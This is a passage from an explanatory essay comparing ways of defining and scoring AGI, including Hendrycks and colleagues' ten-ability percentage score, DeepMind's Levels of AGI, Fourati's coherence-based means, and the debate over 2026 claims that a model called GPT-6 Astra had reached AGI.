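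Profit can also be a poor sign of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people.

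Forecasting websites need definitions that somebody can check years later. Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass four tests. It must do well on a form of the imitation game, Winograd schema sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, and the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms.

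Two of the tests limit the system's experience. It must learn the game in less than 100 hours of play. That is fifty times as much as the Atari 100k benchmark allows, but it is still a serious limit, since DQN scored zero on that game after 39 days. The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Almost any large language model has probably been trained on more than that, so a model with a perfect mathematics score could still fail if the rule is applied strictly.

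Definitions of general AI seldom include reliability, although it matters a lot to users. One exception is a 2022 definition by Marcus, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) list in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. He defines general AI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's.

| Definition | What it measures | Which efficiency counts |
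|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Fast learning, but not compute |
| Chollet | Skill gained from given knowledge and experience | Fast learning, but not compute |
| Wang | Adaptation | Coping with limits of every kind |
| Nilsson | Share of jobs done acceptably | None |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | None stated |
| AI Impacts | Every task | Cost compared with a worker's |
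| Metaculus | Four tests | Limited practice on two of them |
| Marcus | Flexible, general intelligence | Reliability |

### Levels of AGI

Most of these definitions give a finishing line but no way to say how far off it is. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder instead, called *Levels of AGI*. It rates a system's performance and its generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds from Competent upwards:

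| Level | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo is a Virtuoso at one game, while the best language models of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI. AlphaGo's higher level doesn't mean it was closer to general AI, because the scale rates performance and generality separately.

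Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, not how it does it, so AlphaGo would keep its rating even if it ran on a thousand times as many chips. They don't require a general system to have a body, but they do require it to be able to learn new skills. They rate autonomy, or how much people let a system do without supervision, on a separate scale.

The main weakness is the generality dimension, which has only two values, narrow and general. A system that can do half of what people do has to go in the same category as either AlphaGo or a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two values and propose five, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

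The general levels also require a given percentile on "most" tasks, but there is no list of those tasks. A system that beats 99% of skilled adults on 60% of tasks could therefore count as a Virtuoso general AI even if it fails completely at the other 40%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses the scheme as a way to judge claims about AGI. It credits the scheme with making generality explicit and with dividing the question into several levels, which makes it harder to shift the standard for AGI. But it finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified, and there is no set procedure for revising the levels. DeepMind, which builds AI systems itself, also keeps a role in choosing the benchmarks and certifying the results.

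### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues instead measure progress toward AGI as a percentage. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a list of sixteen and based their ten on the rest.

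Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. Working memory, for example, has 2 points for text, 2 for sound, 4 for images and video, and 2 for combining them.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
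| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, for which GPT-4 had no points at all. Reasoning added another 7.

Speed is the only kind of efficiency with its own points in the total score. Ten speed items are worth one point each, and both models earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as much faster than people at those three, but a model gets the full point once it is as fast as a person, so the extra speed doesn't raise its score. Money and compute don't count, so GPT-5 would still have scored 57% if OpenAI had made it a hundred times cheaper to run.

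The score measures sample efficiency only indirectly. A model earns one point for working out an unstated rule from feedback and ten for remembering new things later. A model that could remember everything, but only after a thousand repetitions, would presumably fail many of the memory tasks, such as recalling an address somebody mentioned earlier that day.

The percentage is approximate. Evaluators judge whether a model can do each kind of task using the best tests they can find, rather than a fixed dataset, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different totals. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. Many university graduates would presumably score lower, so 57% doesn't mean 57% of a typical adult's ability.

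The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten equally to reward breadth, and say that other schemes could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 32% if long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage counted for nothing.

### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues, whose approach came close to the strict view in practice, do not calculate a total score. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

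Evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a system and to a large, representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. They would keep the tasks private, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it beat.

A system that beat the median on all ten faculties would be better rounded than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real proportion would be higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

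The two schemes treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues call a model's reliance on web search to make up for an unreliable memory a "capability contortion", because the weakness is still there. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that a history test with search allowed no longer measures memory. The two schemes could rate a model with a poor memory and an excellent search tool quite differently.

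No model had a complete profile when Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026. They found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The gap in learning is awkward because many definitions of general AI depend on the ability to learn.

### One system, several distances

How near a system seems to general AI depends partly on how people combine its scores. Suppose an imaginary system has three abilities, and 100 is the human level on each. Its developers can add 20 points in one of two ways:

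| | Mathematics | Vision | Long-term memory | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 95 | 80 | 5 | 60 | 34 | 5 |
| After work on its strengths | 100 | 95 | 5 | 67 | 36 | 5 |
| After work on memory | 95 | 80 | 25 | 67 | 57 | 25 |

(The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a low score hurts it more than it hurts an average.)

The system is now well over halfway to general AI if it is scored by the average, and both plans bring it equally close. If it is scored by the minimum, it is barely past the start, and improving its strengths doesn't raise the score. The profile, which is just the first three columns, shows that the system is nearly as good as a person at two things and can hardly remember anything. Its poor memory would matter to a company looking for an employee, but might not matter to one choosing a tool for short,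 separate calculations.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average lets brilliance in one area hide a complete failure in another. He applied a whole family of means to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published:

mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more heavily, and as p becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure averages the results for every p from −1 to 1.

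| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

(He uses 58 for GPT-5, a point more than the published total.)

These numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny number. The 16 is consistent with using a millionth of a perfect score. With a thousandth, the geometric mean would have been about 31. No memory test can distinguish a millionth from a thousandth, so we can learn very little about GPT-5 from the 16, and the 24 has some of the same problem. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 30, the average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would jump to about 55.

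Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the numbers matched.

His criticism of the average is still a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with it. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott also write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link.

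Generally intelligent people can fail the weakest-link rule. A blind person, for example, may score zero for vision. A minimum makes sense only for abilities that nothing else can replace, and somebody has to decide which those are. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, under fixed resources, and requires the system to pass a threshold in every family before it moves up a level. A system that fell just short in social interaction would not move up, even if it were superhuman at everything else.

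### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

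The society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The many tests have little in common, ranging from Turing's imitation game and Nilsson's employment test to the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, not Astra. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

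Astra reportedly saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The two lower scores make it difficult to argue that Astra could already do most computer work reliably. But the differences between the three scores don't measure distance from general AI, because the benchmarks aren't equally hard for people.

AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and check it. Even if the proof holds up, it shows what OpenAI's models can do together rather than what Astra can do alone.

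Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Brundage had drawn up for a bet in 2024. They had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others need professional skill, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or converting any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. One requires a system to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, so success depends partly on sample efficiency. Astra's ARC results are encouraging for that task, though the ARC games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

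Three of the ten tasks are far beyond nearly everybody: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Passing eight requires doing at least one of these, so hardly any human would meet this standard for general intelligence. The list is a reasonable basis for a bet about how far AI will get by the end of 2027, but meeting the standard takes more than the breadth of an ordinary person.

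Two weeks after the release, Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported disagreement in both directions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Those models could barely write well, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, much as *Levels of AGI* does, and gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

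Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies adopted the term, thinks today's models don't yet qualify because they are too inefficient. He says a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better. Few people set a standard this strict, which a person with ordinary human efficiency wouldn't meet.

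Ben Goertzel, whose book helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra. He said that it only did faster what he could have done on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. The speedup he describes counts as progress on the inclusive view but not on the strict one.

### Whether to drop the term

If one model can be general AI by a 2023 standard and far from it by another, the term may do more harm than good. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They say the shared word makes people think they agree on an aim when they don't. A vague target also leads to bad science, because nobody can say which result would count against a claim of progress. And it lets people present choices about whose needs AI should serve as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin's group would prefer several specific goals, chosen with the help of more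 disciplines and communities.

Mitchell questions whether intelligence is one general capacity that engineers can scale up. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she contrasted that idea with the view of many people who study minds, who see human intelligence as a collection of abilities suited to human bodies and lives. If that view is right, there may be no single quantity for an AGI score to measure. According to Bennett, she concluded that only long-term scientific investigation will settle the debate.

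A more practical complaint is that people can judge AI without the concept of AGI. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that he doesn't think it matters whether useful models are generally intelligent. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records needs to know how often a model makes mistakes and what each summary costs, and no AGI score provides either figure.

The best reply is that people can sometimes tell whether AI is getting closer to a goal they haven't defined exactly. Doctors don't agree on an exact definition of health, but they can usually tell whether a patient is getting better. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. People who disagree about whether GPT-5 was 57%, 24% or 0% of the way to general AI can still agree that it was closer than GPT-4, or at least no further away. Researchers also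 have good reason to watch whether one system is becoming able to do almost anything, and dropping the term would leave them without a word for that.

Progress toward general AI is clear only when a new system is at least as good as the old one at everything. A laboratory with money for one project might have to choose between better mathematics, a working long-term memory and a tenfold cut in price. An average of the ten abilities would favour whichever ability rose by more points, a weakest-link rule would favour memory, and the AI Impacts wording might favour the price cut. The laboratory therefore has to say which kind of general AI it means before it can choose, which is close to setting the specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted.
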